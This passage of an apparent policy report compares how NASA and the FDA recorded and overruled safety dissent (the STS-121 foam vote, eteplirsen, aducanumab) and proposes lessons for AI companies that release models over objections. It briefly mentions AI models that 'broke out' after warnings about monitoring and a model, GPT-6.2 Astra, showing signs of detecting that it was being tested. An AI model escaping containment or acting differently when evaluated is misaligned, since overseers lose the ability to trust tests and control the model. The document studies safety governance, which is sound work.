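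The two emails about monitoring became news because the models later broke out. If employees had sent similar warnings before 20 other tests that ended without incident, reporters would have had little reason to look for them. The six cases therefore can't show how often OpenAI's objectors are right, or whether the company listens less well than competitors whose disputes have stayed private.

Resignations also give a distorted picture. In February 2026, several employees of AI companies left or spoke out within days of one another, some in protest, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). People who can afford to leave a well-paid job, or who want to warn the public about AI in general, are more visible than a junior tester who loses an argument about one model and stays. Their statements tend to be about the direction of the whole industry, so they are hard to match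 with any decision about a release.

A company could correct much of this by publishing each year how many safety objections it received, how many led to a revised plan, how many it overrode and how long each took. These figures wouldn't reveal anything about its models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count of 28 formal opinions in about a decade doesn't fully describe their results, but no AI developer is known to have released as much. Someone outside the company would need to check the counts, because the company could make them look better by recording only the objections it had settled. The counts would also leave out problems that people noticed but chose not to report.

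## What became of recorded dissent in spaceflight and drug approval

AI companies rarely disclose how they overrule a safety objection. NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have overruled objections under written rules and published much of the paperwork, so outsiders can follow what happened next.

### NASA's dissent rule

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck a wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. In the following years, NASA wrote rules for raising a disagreement with a manager to higher levels of management.

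Under NASA's current rule, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly.

If there is time, the two sides then write one document. It contains the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and likely consequences, and each side's recommendation. They present it to the next level of management, and NASA requires them to inform managers at least two levels above the original decision. The manager who rules must record the decision and send it to the dissenter. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal level by level, up to NASA's Administrator. Technical authorities, officials for engineering,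 safety and health outside the project's chain of command, guide the case through this process.

Writing the document may settle the dispute. If it doesn't, it lets the next manager decide efficiently, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. It also makes it harder for either side to leave out an awkward fact, or for both to overlook one, as they did on the eve of the Challenger launch when they failed to consider the flights without O-ring damage.

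NASA's dissent rule gives nobody the power to block a decision, sets no fixed number of days for a ruling, and does not require the manager to answer each of the dissenter's points. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier version of the rule, also expected dissenters to be competent in the matter under dispute, which could discourage a technician from reporting something odd in another team's work.

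### Two votes against launching Discovery

In June 2006 NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second flight since the loss of Columbia. On the previous flight, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a large ramp on the external fuel tank. Engineers had removed that ramp, but smaller "ice-frost ramps", pieces of foam that cover brackets on the tank, remained.

Many engineers wanted to classify the foam ramps on the shuttle's fuel tank as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam would probably come off with catastrophic results at some point in the shuttle's remaining 17 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*). Other engineers thought the rating was too severe.

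At the two-day flight readiness review, Chris Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its safety chief, voted to wait until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Both men crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate they had to sign, Spaceflight Now reported. Scolese wrote instead, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". He added that he did not intend to appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station. NASA was also preparing a second shuttle for a rescue.

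NASA Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch. He did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating, according to Harwood's *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*. He also relied on the station as a refuge, and he did not want a delay to squeeze the remaining flights needed to finish the station closer together before the shuttle retired in 2010.

Neither dissenter could stop the launch, but their votes affected who took responsibility for it. O'Connor said he voted "no go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin had already heard both men's arguments, so he could not later claim that nobody had told him, and an appeal would have added little.

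The signed certificates also preserved the two officials' objection in their own handwriting, so anyone could check later paraphrases against it. Two days after the review, the two men issued a joint statement through NASA stressing that the crew could return safely, and Harwood reported that they did not oppose the launch. Later that week they told reporters that they did oppose it, according to Spaceflight Now. John Shannon, a senior shuttle manager, suggested that the media had mischaracterised them. Spaceflight Now quoted him as saying that when Griffin went through his reasoning there was "just about 100 percent agreement that yes, we understand", though people can understand a decision without agreeing with it.

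### What the safe landing showed

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July, but its safe return is very weak evidence about who was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 flights, and each flight carried the same risk, the risk per flight was about 4%. Discovery therefore had about a 96% chance of landing safely even if the engineers who wanted the severe rating were correct.

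An observer who thought the risk was equally likely to be 4% or 0.5% should, after one safe flight, lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 49%. Later safe flights do not settle which figure was right either, because NASA subsequently redesigned the ramps.

NASA could get better evidence about the foam by filming the tank during launch, inspecting the shuttle in orbit and counting the pieces that came off. An AI company that releases a model over an objection can similarly learn more from how often users get past a filter than from the absence of a disaster.

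Griffin's decision looks reasonable mainly because, if he had been wrong, the refuge and the rescue shuttle gave the crew a good chance of surviving damage discovered in orbit, though NASA had never tried such a rescue. These preparations addressed the most serious form of the objection, the danger to the crew. They did not reduce the risk of losing the vehicle, which was the objection Scolese and O'Connor had put in writing, and Griffin openly accepted that risk.

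### The eteplirsen dispute

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over the objections of the staff who had reviewed it. Duchenne destroys the muscles and usually kills in early adulthood. Patients have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and eteplirsen is supposed to make the body produce a shortened form of it. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, sought accelerated approval. This allows the FDA to rely on a laboratory measure if the drug's effect on it is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but no regulation defines that phrase.

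After 180 weeks of treatment, dystrophin in the main trial's 12 patients averaged 0.93% of the normal level, and few of them had usable pre-treatment samples for comparison. In a second trial of 12 patients, the average increase was between 0.22% and 0.32% of normal, and only one patient gained more than 1% (Unger, 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the decision, thought a benefit would require about 10%, according to BioPharma Dive. The review team unanimously recommended rejection. Outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, and the vote would have been 7 to 3 without the consumer and patient representatives.

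Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, disagreed. She told the advisers that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the risk of rejecting one that works, a mistake that mostly hurts patients. She thought the older studies linking dystrophin to symptoms were too unreliable to rule out a benefit from small increases, and that the FDA should tolerate more uncertainty about a fatal disease with no approved treatment. The dispute was partly about the evidence and partly about how to weigh wrongly approving a drug against wrongly rejecting one.

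#### How the reviewers stopped arguing

*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired the board that examined Unger's appeal. Woodcock acknowledged that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016 she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, though she had not yet seen even drafts of their reports.

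In June Woodcock wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve eteplirsen within four business days of receiving the second trial's results, if the data showed a "meaningful" increase in dystrophin. The data disappointed her, and the four days passed without an approval. But nobody had defined "meaningful" in advance, and in July she decided to approve the drug.

By then most of the reviewers had given up. When Woodcock circulated her reasons, only three people commented, and two of them only corrected facts or added data. One reviewer told the board that parts of her argument were new and that he knew the relevant studies very well, but that he had not responded because he thought she had made up her mind. The FDA therefore lost expert criticism of its decision, although nobody had forbidden it. Borio's board feared that Woodcock's conduct had "chilled scientific debate".

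#### An appeal that nobody decided on the science

Unger appealed on 18 July. The FDA's rules allowed for a panel of experts to advise the centre director, but Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip it. The panel could have taken another 50 business days, and it would have advised Woodcock, whose decision Unger was disputing.

The case went instead to Borio's board, which could examine only whether the centre had considered the evidence and given Unger a hearing. It found that the centre had done both. The board also noted that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objection, and that she had resolved it in her own favour. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint experts to do so. Borio herself thought the data did not support approval, and said so.

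On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock because he thought a commissioner should overrule a centre director only if the available data could not support the director's decision. Almost any serious argument would pass that test when the standard is as vague as "reasonably likely". He answered the complaints about procedure more directly. He was troubled that Woodcock had told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", so he asked her about it and concluded that she had decided on scientific grounds.

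Califf later said he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). This is a good reason for a commissioner to stay out of the science, but his deferral meant that nobody independent of the dispute ruled on it. He could have followed the same principle by appointing the expert panel.

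The appeal had one advantage over the nuclear regulator's process, because the FDA held off the approval for about two months until the ruling. The FDA then published the file, including Unger's appeal and Borio's criticism. The file shows, for example, that Woodcock wrote in her decision of 14 July that she had read a memorandum Unger did not finish until 16 July. She told the board that she already knew his views.

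#### The evidence since 2016

As a condition of the approval, Sarepta had to run another trial to confirm that the drug helped patients. "We eagerly await learning more," Woodcock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016). The trial began in July 2020 and ended on 7 September 2026, almost ten years after the approval, according to DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*. Sarepta does not appear to have published the results by early December.

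The trial compares the approved dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram with doses of 100 and 200. The FDA's reviewers had recommended testing at least 200 before the approval, because they suspected that 30 was too low. If the higher doses work better, the reviewers were right about the dose, and some boys have spent years on too little of the drug. If all three groups do equally well, the result will be hard to interpret, because nobody received a placebo.

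Other evidence is mixed. The trial that supplied the second set of dystrophin data treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, and their dystrophin reached 0.63% of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. The boys declined more slowly than similar boys in records from outside the trial, but that comparison is much weaker than a randomised one. *Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a 2026 review, estimates that drugs of this type preserve walking for 1.5 to 1.8 years, less than steroids do. That would still be a real benefit, so Woodcock may yet be right about the drug.

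Unger had also warned that the decision would lower the standard for later drugs. In 2019 and 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to two similar Sarepta drugs. The confirmatory trial of the two drugs, in 225 patients, found no statistically significant improvement in how fast boys climbed stairs, according to Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Provides Regulatory Update on AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®* (2026). Sarepta has still applied for full approval of both, and the FDA expects to decide by 28 February 2027. The company has not applied for full approval of eteplirsen, according to Asianet Newsable's *SRPT Stock Climbs After Sarepta Seeks Permanent FDA Nod* (2026).

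Meanwhile, the three drugs brought in $240.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026). A company that is already selling a product has little reason to hurry a test that could take it off the market.

### Aducanumab

The FDA overrode its advisers in 2021 when it approved Biogen's aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. One of the drug's two large trials had failed. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether the other trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

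In June 2021 the FDA gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. The agency's advisers had objected to a different case for approval, and the agency had not asked them to vote on this one. Three of them resigned. An AI company might similarly answer an objection to its tests by citing a safeguard that the objectors never had a chance to examine.

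Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen, citing business priorities, announced that it would abandon both the drug and the trial. The drug's failure in the market does not prove the advisers right, and the trial that might have settled the question will not be finished.

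Congress had already tightened the rules for accelerated approval with a law passed in December 2022. The law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and makes it easier to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

### What the written overrides achieved

| | STS-121 | Eteplirsen | Aducanumab |
|---|---|---|---|
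| Who objected | The chief engineer and the safety chief | The review team and seven of 13 advisers | Ten of 11 advisers |
| Who overruled them | The Administrator | The centre director, with the commissioner deferring to her | Senior FDA officials |
| Duty to answer each point | None, but he gave reasons publicly | None; the commissioner answered procedural complaints and left the science to the director | None towards the advisers |
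| Main condition | A refuge for the crew and a rescue plan | A confirmatory trial after approval | A confirmatory trial after approval |
| What became of the condition | In place at launch | Trial finished after almost ten years | Trial abandoned |

In all three cases the official who wanted to proceed did so, despite the written procedures for objecting. In the eteplirsen case, the formal appeal did not even get the objectors an independent answer. But the procedures made the decision-makers' reasoning public and recorded the objections in the objectors' own words, so people could test both against later evidence.

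The timing of the conditions mattered more than the amount of documentation. NASA arranged its safeguard before the launch, when the people who wanted to fly still had a reason to make the safeguard work. The FDA approved drugs on the promise of later trials, and could then enforce those promises only by threatening to take a medicine away from desperate patients.

An AI company that overrides a safety objection could make its approval expire. If reviewers object that a filter needs more testing, for example, the company might release the model to 50 vetted users for 30 days, after which access would end unless an independent tester confirmed that the filter works. The product team would then have as much reason as the objectors to get the test finished.

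### How far the comparison applies to AI

NASA and the FDA had better-established tests than AI developers have. NASA had flown the shuttle 114 times before STS-121, and the FDA could send staff into the laboratory to watch the dystrophin measurements. Staff at each agency still disagreed about what the results meant. AI reviewers face the same difficulty, and a model may also detect that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of doing. An AI company may therefore find it harder to write a condition that a later test can settle.

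The officials who overruled the objections worked for public agencies and did not stand to profit from the launch or the drug. Patients' groups and members of Congress still pressured the FDA, and at least two of eteplirsen's reviewers had left or were leaving the agency by August 2016. An AI executive also faces commercial pressure, and no law requires the company to publish its reviewers' dissents. If the company keeps them secret, outsiders cannot compare the objections with what happened later.

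Schedules differ even more. Califf ruled 60 days after Unger appealed, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 50 days after deciding to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial ended almost ten years after the drug was approved. If a test of an AI model took even a tenth of that time, it would end after about a year, when most customers might already be using a newer model.

Like the AI disputes that became public, these three famous cases are unlikely to be typical of the objections the two agencies have overruled.
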